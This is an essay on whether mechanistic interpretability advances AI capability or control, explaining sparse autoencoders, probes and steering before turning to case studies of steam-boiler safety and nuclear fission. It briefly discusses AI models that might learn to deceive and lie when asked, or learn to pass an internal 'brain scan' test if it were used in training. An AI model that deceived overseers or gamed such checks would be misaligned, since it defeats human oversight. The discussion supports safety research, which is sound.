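# Does mechanistic understanding of AI more often improve capability or control?

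## The dispute, and how each case is judged

Interpretability is research that explains how AI models work by studying their internal computations. Most of its practitioners hope it will make AI safer, because engineers who can see why a model behaves as it does could catch and correct dangerous behaviour early. But people who understand a machine can usually improve it too, and by 2023 researchers were publicly arguing over whether interpretability does more to make AI powerful than to control it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Settling the dispute also requires comparing the gains in safety with the gains in capability, because an insight could make models somewhat safer and much more powerful.

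### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. In a language model, the text goes in as numbers, dozens of layers multiply and add them, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word. Researchers call the multipliers weights. A large model has billions of them, and nobody picks their values. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's prediction with the real next word, adjusts every weight slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People write the training procedure but not the program it produces. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, borrows Olah's phrase in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such systems are "grown more than they are built". A programmer wrote the function that lets a food-delivery customer tip the driver, but when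 a model summarises a financial document, nobody can point to the lines that made it choose one word over another.

The network's makers can print every weight and every activation (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input), but they have no way to tell what these numbers mean.

An obvious way to study a network is to pick one neuron, a single unit, and see what activates it. This worked fairly well on image models, where researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and traced how it drew on others that responded to wheels in the lower part of the picture. But according to Amodei, most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three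 concepts that rarely occur together. It can give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone doesn't reliably identify which one is present, but the activations of both neurons together do.

A pattern of this kind, spread over the activations and standing for a recognisable concept, is a feature. To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder, to undo the mixing. It takes the activations *a*, turns them into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and rebuilds the activations from that list as *â*. Training minimises

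‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the resulting list, few entries are active on any one input, and many of those entries match something a person can name, such as music that expresses discontent, which is one of Amodei's examples. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion concepts or more. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field's methods, reports that attempts to use maps of a model's features for jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler techniques.

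A probe, one of the simplest techniques, is a small classifier that detects one property, such as harmful intent, from a model's activations. Researchers record the activations for, say, a thousand harmful requests and a thousand harmless ones, then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. Barez and colleagues say that academic work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, but they caution that a probe can find information in the activations that the model never uses.

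Steering tests more directly whether a model uses the direction *v* that represents a concept. While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations *a*, giving *a* + α*v*. A negative α weakens the concept. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Probes and steering can both work when nobody knows why. Mechanistic understanding requires a tested account of which inner parts and processes produce a behaviour. For example, when a model studied at Anthropic was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated a feature for Dallas, which activated one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to give Austin. This account predicts that replacing the Texas feature with another state's should change the answer to that state's capital. A useful tool that reads activations is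 weak evidence that *understanding* helped, because such a tool can work without this kind of account.

### Capability, control and the changes that count as both

Capability is what a system can do, or how efficiently it can do it. Control is people's ability to predict, inspect, limit, correct or regulate the system. A model that refuses more requests is therefore not under better control if people can't predict which ones it will refuse.

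Many changes improve both capability and control. A model that hallucinates less (states fewer invented facts as true) does more useful work and is also easier to predict. A capability gain that results from work meant to improve safety is called a capability spillover. Classifying a change that improves both as only one or the other would settle the dispute by definition, so each case needs measurements of both general ability and the safety property, before and after the change.

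Commercial use also makes gains in control hard to separate from gains in capability. Amodei notes that lenders cannot use an opaque model where the law requires them to explain mortgage decisions. A model whose decisions people could explain could be sold to those lenders without being more capable, which is a gain in control by the definitions above. The sales would also earn money that AI companies could spend on larger models.

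### "More often", "more" and "more for its size"

People who ask whether interpretability helps capability or control more may be asking which effect occurs more often, which is larger, or which is larger relative to the effort already going into each, and these questions can have different answers.

The number of cases on each side depends heavily on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) writes that he could list very many cases in which interpretability improved models, but still had no safety success to point to. Because he supports the field, the admission carries some weight. His example of a missed chance is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter its users extremely. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions.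 As far as the public knows, nobody examined the model's internals. But Potts applies different rules to the two lists. For capability, he counts informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks behave as interpretability "in a broad sense". Informal analysis also found the cause of the flattery, yet he does not count it for safety. Under a consistent rule, either the capability list would be shorter or the safety list would include this case.

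The size of the findings' effects is harder to judge than their number because a few findings may matter more than all the rest. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, made this point in 2023 in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety publish. The post was about H3, a language-model design that handles longer inputs. Its inventors credited interpretability work as an inspiration. Chan knew of other papers that gave similar credit, but of no resulting advance that had lasted as models grew. He concluded that each new case is a poor guide to the trend because so few advances last, but that one that did last could have a very large effect.

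Most participants seem to care about the relative reading, since they think of the matter as a race. In *d0themath's shortform*, d0themath, another LessWrong writer, complains that people compare "capabilities advancements" with "safety advancements" by feel, when they could measure both in time. The useful comparison is then between how much sooner a piece of work brings reliable control and how much sooner it brings disaster. By that measure, releasing an openly available model that trails the leading companies' private ones might favour safety, because it doesn't advance the frontier and safety researchers do much of their work on such models. d0themath also observes that hardly anyone makes such estimates, even for whole research programmes, which should be easier to assess than a single paper.

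### The three positions

The most hopeful position is that control gains more because so few people work on it. Many thousands of engineers work on improving models and have plenty of other ideas to try. Far fewer people work on understanding and restraining models, so one good insight should make a larger difference to their work. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, came close to this view in the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*. He thought that interpretability was still some way from being dangerous, that the value of building a thriving academic field outweighed some spillover into capability, and that persuading capability researchers to switch to interpretability would be a gain in itself. These are reasons to grow the field, but they don't show that each insight favours control.

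Amodei's essay is the best-known general argument on the same side. He argues that many of the risks people fear from AI stem from its opacity. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive, because it could lie when asked, and they find ways around its safeguards only by chance. His goal is something like a brain scan for models, which would detect faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He wants developers to keep this test out of training so that models don't learn to pass it. In 2025 he expected such a scan within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He considered the work urgent because he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

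Amodei does not consider whether the same scan would speed up capability work. Yet he wants it to report a model's "cognitive strengths and weaknesses", and developers need to know a model's weaknesses to build a stronger one. To spur rival companies to invest, he also writes that Anthropic plans to gain a commercial edge from interpretability, above all with customers who will pay extra for explanations of decisions. This shows that a leading developer expects to profit from the research, and that its funders have more than one reason to pay for it. It does not prove that interpretability mainly serves capability, because the product here is explanation.

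The opposing view is that capability gains more from mechanistic understanding, because it is easier to improve and more people are ready to use an insight for that purpose. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie defended a version of this view in a public debate with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher then at Apollo Research. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (Segerie and Bushnaq, 2023) sets out the debate in full. Segerie argued that if researchers rewrote GPT-4 as ordinary code with a note on every function, programmers could immediately optimise it piece by piece. He considered the safety benefit less certain, because a function that detects guns serves attack as well as defence, and a description of what it does would not reveal the danger. His claim concerns complete reverse engineering, which nobody had come near, and does not automatically apply to a modest finding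 about one behaviour.

The comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* contain a fuller version of the argument. It holds that exploratory research finds whatever is easiest to reach, and that little of this has to do with "alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what people intend (most of which counts as control in this report), so most of the findings will help capability, whatever the researchers hoped for. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a later LessWrong post, suggests that AI companies may support interpretability because it would expose inefficiencies inside their models. It compares this to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and argues that a rocket that can land on a chosen part of the Moon is much like one that can land on a chosen city. This is thin evidence, because the post reasons from incentives and cites only one model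 design in support.

Bushnaq holds the third position, that improving capability and improving control draw on the same knowledge and nobody can separate them. He would like to understand language models so well that a programmer could write one by hand, without training. That understanding would make people less confused about neural networks in general, and clearing up a confusion in science tends to have many uses. Quantum mechanics made both the laser and the atomic bomb possible, and people could not have conceived of either before it. *On optimism for interpretability*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, similarly promises fruit "in both expected and unexpected ways". Bushnaq accepts the risk of improving capability because he sees no shortcut. Engineers can build a new billion-dollar apparatus that works the first time only because they have a solid theory of it, and he thinks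 building a machine cleverer than its makers will require a theory at least as solid.

The same knowledge may well serve both capability and control, but that would not make its effects on them equal. One use can come decades before the other, need far more money, or never arrive. Some who worry about spillover also doubt that the two are inseparable. For example, the H3 thread proposes research aimed narrowly at what models value, a remedy that makes sense only if some findings help control much more than capability.

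### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the first two positions differ. Suppose capability work amounts to 100 units of effort and control work to 5, and a new insight is worth 2 extra units to each. Capability grows by 2% and control by 40%, so control gains far more in relative terms, though both gain the same amount in absolute terms. Now suppose the larger group is much better at turning the insight into results, so that it adds 8 units to capability and only 0.2 to control. Capability then grows by 8% and control by 4%, so capability gains more even in relative terms.

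| Insight adds to capability (100 units) | Insight adds to control (5 units) | Relative gain in capability | Relative gain in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.2 | 8% | 4% |

The middle row is the break-even point. The relative gains are equal only when the insight adds twenty times as much to capability as to control, because twenty is the ratio of 100 to 5.

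Each percentage is the gain per unit of existing effort. If every unit on either side benefited equally from an insight, capability would gain twenty times as much in total, but the percentages would be the same. A small field therefore has no automatic advantage. The hopeful position requires an insight to give both sides roughly the same total benefit however many people they employ, as might happen if one team could write a tool that everyone else simply used. The opposing position gets less support than it seems to from "more people". Having more people increases capability's absolute gain, but capability gains more on the relative reading only if each unit of its effort benefits more from the insight than each unit of control effort.

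The remaining term is "easier", and a reply in the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thread shows that it could support either side. If a goal is easy because many routes lead to it, one more adds little, whereas a single workable route to a goal that has hardly any may help a great deal. Capability could therefore be the easier problem and still gain less from an insight. How much each side actually gains is an empirical question.

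### Four questions for every case

Interpretability is a young field, so some of the evidence has to come from older sciences, where the consequences of an explanation have had time to appear. Asking the same four questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Did the explanation come before the working thing? If people already had a machine that worked, the explanation cannot have created the capability, although it may have improved it. Neural networks are in this position, since they worked before anyone could explain them.
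2. What did people first use the explanation for? The first use shows who was ready to act on it. Later uses may be larger, so the answer bears on speed more than on size.
3. Would the gain have come without it? An inventor's thanks to an earlier paper show influence, but trial and error might have reached the same design a year later. The same doubt applies to safeguards, some of which people could have adopted from experience alone.
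4. What besides knowledge did control require? A safeguard may need a law, an inspector, an instrument or somebody willing to bear the cost. Where it needed all of these, the explanation deserves only part of the credit, and years may separate knowing from controlling.

The five historical cases are steam boilers, nuclear fission, metal fatigue, drug safety and genetic engineering. The four AI cases are changes to model design, probes that monitor models in use, inspection of models before release, and the use of interpretability in training. Each case has a reasonably distinct explanation and a record of how people used that explanation. The historical cases also differ in whether the device or the theory came first, and AI researchers already use two of them as comparisons. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, likens present-day AI to the early steam engine, which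 needed a science before people could prevent its disasters. Bushnaq's comparison is with the bomb, which came out of nuclear physics. Both comparisons make causal claims that can be checked against historians' evidence.

The nine cases can show how an explanation came to be used for capability or control, how long that took, and what had to be in place first, but they can't show how often each outcome occurs. They were chosen rather than sampled, and well-documented episodes tend to be those that ended in a famous machine or a famous accident, since an explanation that changed nothing leaves little to write about. If six of the nine favoured control, nobody could infer that two-thirds of all explanations do. Estimating that proportion would require a defined population of discoveries and a rule for sampling it, which is closer to what statistical studies of science and invention attempt.

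## Steam engines and boiler explosions

Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone correctly understood how they turned heat into work. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical one in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down, which raised a pump rod at the other end of a beam. Crawford (2018), a writer on the history of technology, points out that this design relied on some knowledge of atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the 1600s. Thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, did not yet exist.

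### Better engines without a theory

Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot by burning a bushel of coal. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* puts the duty of the old atmospheric engines at 7,037,800. A Cornish bushel of coal weighed about 94 pounds and released roughly a billion foot-pounds of heat when burned, so these engines turned about 0.7% of the coal's energy into useful work. The engineer John Smeaton raised the duty of this type of engine by 40 to 50% without a new theory of heat.

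James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, noticed in the 1760s that the jet of cold water also chilled the cylinder, so much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. He added a separate condenser, a second vessel that stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. According to *The Cornish Pumping Engine*, seventeen of his engines had an average duty of 19,569,000 in 1793, or about 2% of the coal's energy. This was 2.8 times the duty of the old engines, but less than twice what Smeaton had achieved.

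How much Watt owed to science is disputed. Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it turns to steam without getting any hotter. Watt found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling, and Black explained why when Watt asked him. Crawford holds that this understanding led directly to the separate condenser. But Watt said he made the measurement before he heard the explanation. He later denied that Black's theory had suggested the condenser, though he credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment. The physics partly supports his denial, because the condenser saves heat that would otherwise be used to rewarm the cylinder, and an engineer can notice and measure that loss without a theory of latent heat.

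The next large gains came from shared records, while physicists had still not settled what heat was. Mine engineers in Cornwall published the duty of their engines every month in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* studies the *Reporter* as a source of information for designers. In 1828, for example, Samuel Grose greatly improved one mine's engine by insulating its pipes and valves, and the *Reporter* published the result for others to copy. Engineers also fitted larger pipes and faster valves, and let the steam expand further in the cylinder. According to the magazine Farm Collector, the Cornish engine peaked in the 1840s, at an efficiency that ordinary piston engines did not match for years.

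### What Carnot's theory added

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs. According to the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, he wrongly thought that as much heat left an engine as entered it, like water passing through a waterwheel. An engine actually converts part of the heat into work. Physicists corrected this error and gave the theory a sound basis only after 1850.

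In the corrected theory, an engine takes in heat Qh at temperature Th, gives off heat Qc at a lower temperature Tc, and turns the difference into work. For the best possible engine, Qc/Qh equals Tc/Th, with temperatures in kelvins, so

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

An engine with steam at 423 K (150 °C) and a condenser at 313 K (40 °C) can turn at most 1 − 313/423, or 26%, of the heat into work. The rest goes into the condenser.

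Engineers had learned by trial and error which changes saved coal, but not how much more they could save. A Watt engine with steam at about 373 K and a condenser at 313 K had a maximum possible efficiency of 16%, but achieved only about 2%. The formula also showed that no change to the valves, cylinder or working fluid could raise the efficiency of an engine running between 423 K and 313 K above 26%. Engineers could exceed that limit only by widening the temperature gap. Using steam at 473 K raises the limit to 34%, but the boiler must then hold about 15 atmospheres instead of 5. Engineers therefore had a reason to use higher pressures, but the theory gave them no way to tell whether a boiler would withstand them.

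### Why boilers burst

Engineers began raising steam pressure long before they had this theory. At the start of the nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick wanted an engine light enough to move itself, so he drove the piston with high-pressure steam and released the steam into the air. Steamboats on the western rivers of the United States also used high-pressure engines, and many of their boilers exploded. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 of these explosions in the three decades after the first deadly one, in 1816. The explanation for them came from research into how heat and pressure make metal fail, which was separate from the science that made engines efficient. Hoogland's comparison of AI with the early steam engine therefore needs a qualification.

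Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that the pump feeding the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The water level sank, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Boatmen knew that low water was dangerous but not why. Some thought that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. Others thought that new water entering an overheated boiler flashed into high-pressure steam and burst it. Many were sure that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

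In 1830, after an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people, Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians regard the budget of about $1,500 as the first federal research grant. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work. His team built a glass boiler 14 inches long, so they could watch the water while they read its temperature and pressure, and a larger iron boiler inside a brick furnace. They found no sign that water split into gases. When they injected water into a boiler full of overheated steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. In a quarry outside the city, they raised the pressure in test boilers gradually until the boilers burst, which showed that a boiler can explode violently without a sudden jump in pressure.

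Bache's team also tested a safety device that French law required in boilers, a plug of alloy that would melt at a set temperature to give warning or let out steam. They found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plug unreliable, and Bache solved this by enclosing the alloy in a tube. Walter Johnson, a chemist, built a machine to measure how strong iron and copper remained at high temperatures. The Institute reported to Congress in 1836 and 1837. Bache added a draft law that would have set a minimum thickness for boiler plate and made inspectors test every boiler at three times its working pressure.

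### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Congress passed a law only after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing well over a hundred people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* left out almost all of the Institute's technical advice. An inspector only had to give his opinion that a boiler was "sound and fit for use", and the boat's owner paid him five dollars for it. According to Mashaw (2008), captains could pick the most lenient inspector along their route.

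The 1838 law relied mainly on fear of punishment. It treated a burst boiler as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In *United States v. Farnham* (1853), a federal court in New York held that prosecutors did not have to show wilful misconduct by the captain. But juries would not convict men of manslaughter for simple carelessness. According to Mashaw, the law led to eighteen prosecutions and nine convictions in its first ten years, and six of those convicted later had all or part of their penalties lifted.

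In 1852 the U.S. Congress created a permanent inspection service under nine supervising inspectors. Local inspectors now drew salaries, so they no longer competed for fees. They could summon witnesses, order repairs, and grant or revoke engineers' and pilots' licences. The law required a yearly pressure test, iron plates with the maker's stamp, and a water supply that worked even when the boat stood still. Anyone who overloaded a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison.

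### What an inspector could check

Pressure inside a cylindrical boiler pushes its two halves apart, and the wall on either side holds them together. The stress in the wall is

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

The 1852 law allowed at most 110 pounds per square inch in a new boiler 42 inches across with plates a quarter of an inch thick. At that pressure, the stress in the plates is 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. *Boilers for Stationary Engines*, an old engineering handbook, gives an average breaking strength of 52,485 pounds per square inch for boiler plate and about 41,600 for a joint with a single row of rivets. The joint was about 4.5 times as strong as it needed to be, without allowing for the metal lost to rivet holes. If rust thinned the plate to an eighth of an inch, the stress would double to 18,480. Inspectors had to rate other sizes against the same standard,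 so a boiler 48 inches across with quarter-inch plates could carry only about 96 pounds per square inch.

The handbook also quotes Johnson's method for calculating the force on the boiler's ends. Working through it gives a stress along the boiler's length that is half the stress around its circumference, which is why a plain cylinder tends to split along its side.

For the yearly test, inspectors pumped the boiler full of water to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this way does far less damage than one full of steam. The test could expose thin plates and bad rivets, but because the boiler was cold, it could not show how the metal would behave when the water ran low and the fire overheated it. Lawmakers had to depend on reliable pumps, water gauges and competent engineers to guard against that danger.

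### What brought the deaths down

The Treasury reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the 1852 law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which by the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. Even with the first figure halved, deaths fell by about 60% while traffic grew.

Langlois and colleagues adjusted for traffic by estimating explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew, for each year from 1825 to 1860. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 law and a clear effect of the 1852 law, but the rate had been falling since the 1820s. Averages of their yearly figures separate the effect of the 1852 law from that longer decline.

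| Period | Explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1845–1852, actual | 0.0087 |
| 1853–1860, projected from the earlier pattern | 0.0064 |
| 1853–1860, actual | 0.0024 |

A little over a third of the fall would have happened anyway, and the rest came with the break in the trend around 1852. This split is rough because it rests on only eight years of data after the law. Shortly before the law passed, boats had also adopted better equipment, including glass water gauges and a separate "doctor" pump that kept feeding the boilers at the dock. The pump dealt directly with low water, and boatmen's experience was enough reason to fit one.

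Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, but in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it. *Not Originally Intended*, a reply to Mashaw in the Claremont Review of Books, likewise argues that the government's useful contribution was information that owners could not have produced themselves. The spread of this information may explain part of the long decline, but it fits the sudden break less well. When Langlois and colleagues moved the break in their model to 1850, just after the new report came out, they found no significant effect.

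Mashaw gives most of the credit to administration. He notes that the technical rules of 1852 were cruder than those France had had since 1823, and that the real novelty was a permanent body of inspectors who could make rules and withhold licences. Comparing the two American laws supports him, since Congress had the Institute's findings before it passed either. The comparison also suggests that liability did little. The 1838 law relied heavily on liability, with no visible effect. Explosions fell after the 1852 law, even though Langlois and colleagues report that it dropped the presumption that a burst boiler meant negligence.

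Scientific backing did not guarantee a good safeguard either. In the 1850s the Treasury had hundreds of steamboats fitted with the Evans safety guard, a warning device that used a melting alloy. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) finds that the device apparently worked badly and that the boats' engineers resented it as a threat to their authority. Their opposition had ended its use by the early 1860s.

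Boilers on land remained dangerous for much longer. They killed many people in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century, but *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) shows that no system of regular state inspection followed. In the United States, an insurance company counted 365 boiler explosions in 1897. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915, and states and cities gave such rules legal force. Farm Collector reports that the code bars boilers with overlapping seams from high-pressure service after 20 years, because cracks in the seams grow slowly and are hard to find.

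### Answers to the four questions

1. **Did the explanation come before the working thing?** No. Newcomen's engine came about 140 years before a sound theory of heat, and steamboats had been running for more than two decades when the Institute began its experiments.
2. **What did people first use the explanation for?** Engineers used thermodynamics to get more work from their coal, which is capability. Bache used the boiler research to draft safety rules, which is control, although a builder who can calculate wall stress can also design for higher pressure.
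3. **Would the gain have come without it?** The gains in efficiency up to the 1840s did come without thermodynamics. Explosions would probably have kept falling without the Institute's research, and France had regulated boilers before it began. How much faster they fell because of the research is unknown.
4. **What besides knowledge did control require?** It took salaried inspectors who could refuse a licence, a practical test, iron of known quality, and enough deaths to move Congress. Sixteen years passed between the Institute's first report and a law that worked.

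## Nuclear fission, reactors and bombs

Physicists explained nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, in early 1939. A team in Chicago started the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The theory came before the technology, whereas people ran steam engines for more than a century without a sound theory of heat. If capability and control ever draw on the same knowledge, as Bushnaq believes they do in AI, they should do so in nuclear fission.

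### How a nucleus splits

In the mid-1930s Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and thought they had made elements heavier than uranium. According to *Nuclear fission* (Mumpower, 2026), the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann corrected the mistake in Berlin in December 1938. They carefully separated the products and found barium, which has 56 protons, while uranium has 92. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled Germany that year, and she worked out an explanation over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch.

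Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electric charges of its protons push it apart. In uranium the two nearly balance, so the energy that an absorbed neutron brings can stretch the drop until it splits. How close a nucleus is to splitting depends on the ratio

x = energy of repulsion / (2 × surface energy)

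A nucleus with x = 1 would split without any help. With Mumpower's coefficients, uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, has an x of about 0.76.

Meitner and Frisch estimated that splitting a nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, and modern measurements agree. Splitting binds each of the roughly 236 particles in the nucleus more tightly by about 0.9 million electronvolts, for a total of about 212 million. A kilogram of uranium-235 can therefore release as much energy as 2,700 tonnes of coal.

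In *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, Frisch (1939) also used the explanation to predict that the pieces of a split nucleus would fly out at great speed and register on a detector. Laboratories in Europe and North America confirmed fission within weeks. Niels Bohr had helped to develop the liquid-drop picture years earlier without seeing that it allowed for fission. According to Frisch's account on the Nuclear Museum's website, when he told Bohr the news, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have been!"

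### Why a reactor is controllable

A nucleus that splits also releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Physicists describe such a chain reaction by its multiplication factor *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power is steady when *k* is 1, rises when *k* is above 1 and falls when *k* is below 1. In March 1939 one team in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York found that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable. The true average is about 2.5 neutrons per fission.

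Suppose k is 1.001 and each generation lasts ℓ = 0.0001 seconds. Power then grows as

P(t) = P(0) × e^((k − 1)t/ℓ)

so it multiplies by e, or about 2.7, every ℓ/(k − 1) = 0.1 seconds. BYU's *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of university course notes, gives the result for a full second, in which power would grow about 22,000-fold. No operator or motor could push in a control rod fast enough.

Fortunately, about 0.65% of the neutrons come late. Some fragments of split nuclei are unstable and emit a neutron only when they decay, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. The average time between generations is then

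0.9935 × 0.0001 + 0.0065 × 12.8 ≈ 0.083 seconds

With k still at 1.001, power rises by only 1.2% in one second and takes about 83 seconds to grow by a factor of e.

Averaging prompt and delayed neutrons works only while k is very close to 1. The course slides *Power Changes in a Critical Reactor* (2004) treat the two separately. Prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, multiply by k × 0.9935 in each generation. At k = 1.001 that factor is 0.9945, so a chain of prompt neutrons alone would die out, and power can grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrive. But when k passes about 1.0065, the point engineers call prompt critical, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves.

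| k | Time to grow by a factor of e, using one average lifetime | The same, treating prompt and delayed neutrons separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 830 s | 820 s |
| 1.001 | 83 s | 70 s |
| 1.005 | 17 s | 4 s |
| 1.01 | 8 s | 0.03 s |

At 1.001 the simple average is already somewhat optimistic. It also leaves out a power jump of about 18% in the first second or so, before the slow growth begins. At 1.01 it is wrong by a factor of nearly 300. The Chernobyl reactor went past prompt critical in 1986, and according to the slides, its power rose from 7% to 10,000% of normal in under two seconds.

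### From measurement to machine

Physicists were thinking about how to control a chain reaction three and a half years before the first reactor. In May 1939, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) discussed the danger of an explosion.

A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington had noticed the delayed neutrons by February 1939, but a designer needed to know how many there were and how late they came. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, says that a team in Chicago measured both in 1942. The team used a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, to bombard 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons. Then they switched it off and filmed the dials of a neutron counter, which kept registering neutrons for up to 13 minutes. About 1% of the neutrons, give or take 0.2 percentage points,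 came at least a hundredth of a second late.

According to Smyth, a typical reactor was to have a k of no more than 1.01 with every control removed, and no single rod was to change k by more than 0.002. If 1% of the neutrons were delayed, as measured in 1942, the prompt neutrons in such a reactor would multiply by at most 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, just short of prompt critical. With today's figure of 0.65%, the same reactor would be past prompt critical. The limit on each rod was the sounder protection because it did not depend on an exact value for the delayed fraction.

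Fermi's first reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium in a Chicago squash court, would have gained power even more slowly. Smyth puts its k at about 1.0006 with every absorber out, so its power would have taken roughly two minutes to grow by a factor of e. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, limited the reaction, and electric motors pushed in another rod whenever the power rose too high. On 2 December 1942 the pile ran at half a watt.

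A bomb releases its energy far too quickly for delayed neutrons to matter, so this piece of physics might look like pure control. But without it nobody could have run a large reactor, and the government wanted large reactors because they turn common uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. The reactors at Hanford in Washington State made the plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Control of the reactor was what made the weapon possible. (The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which required separation plants instead of a reactor.)

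### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. When he heard of fission in January 1939, he urged Fermi, then at Columbia, to keep quiet about it. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, to warn him about bombs and say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on a plan.

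In mid-March, as German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia teams sent their neutron results to the *Physical Review*. Szilard argued for holding them back. Fermi considered publication a matter of scientific morality, but gave in to the majority and asked the journal to wait. Then the teams learned that the French had already reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

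Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but delay the printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and feared losing both credit and money for work on nuclear power. He also thought the secret was out. An American news release had described the Carnegie group's delayed neutrons, and a later one wrongly equated them with his own discovery. Szilard cabled back that the delayed neutrons were harmless, but did not persuade him. On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission,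 which was too high.

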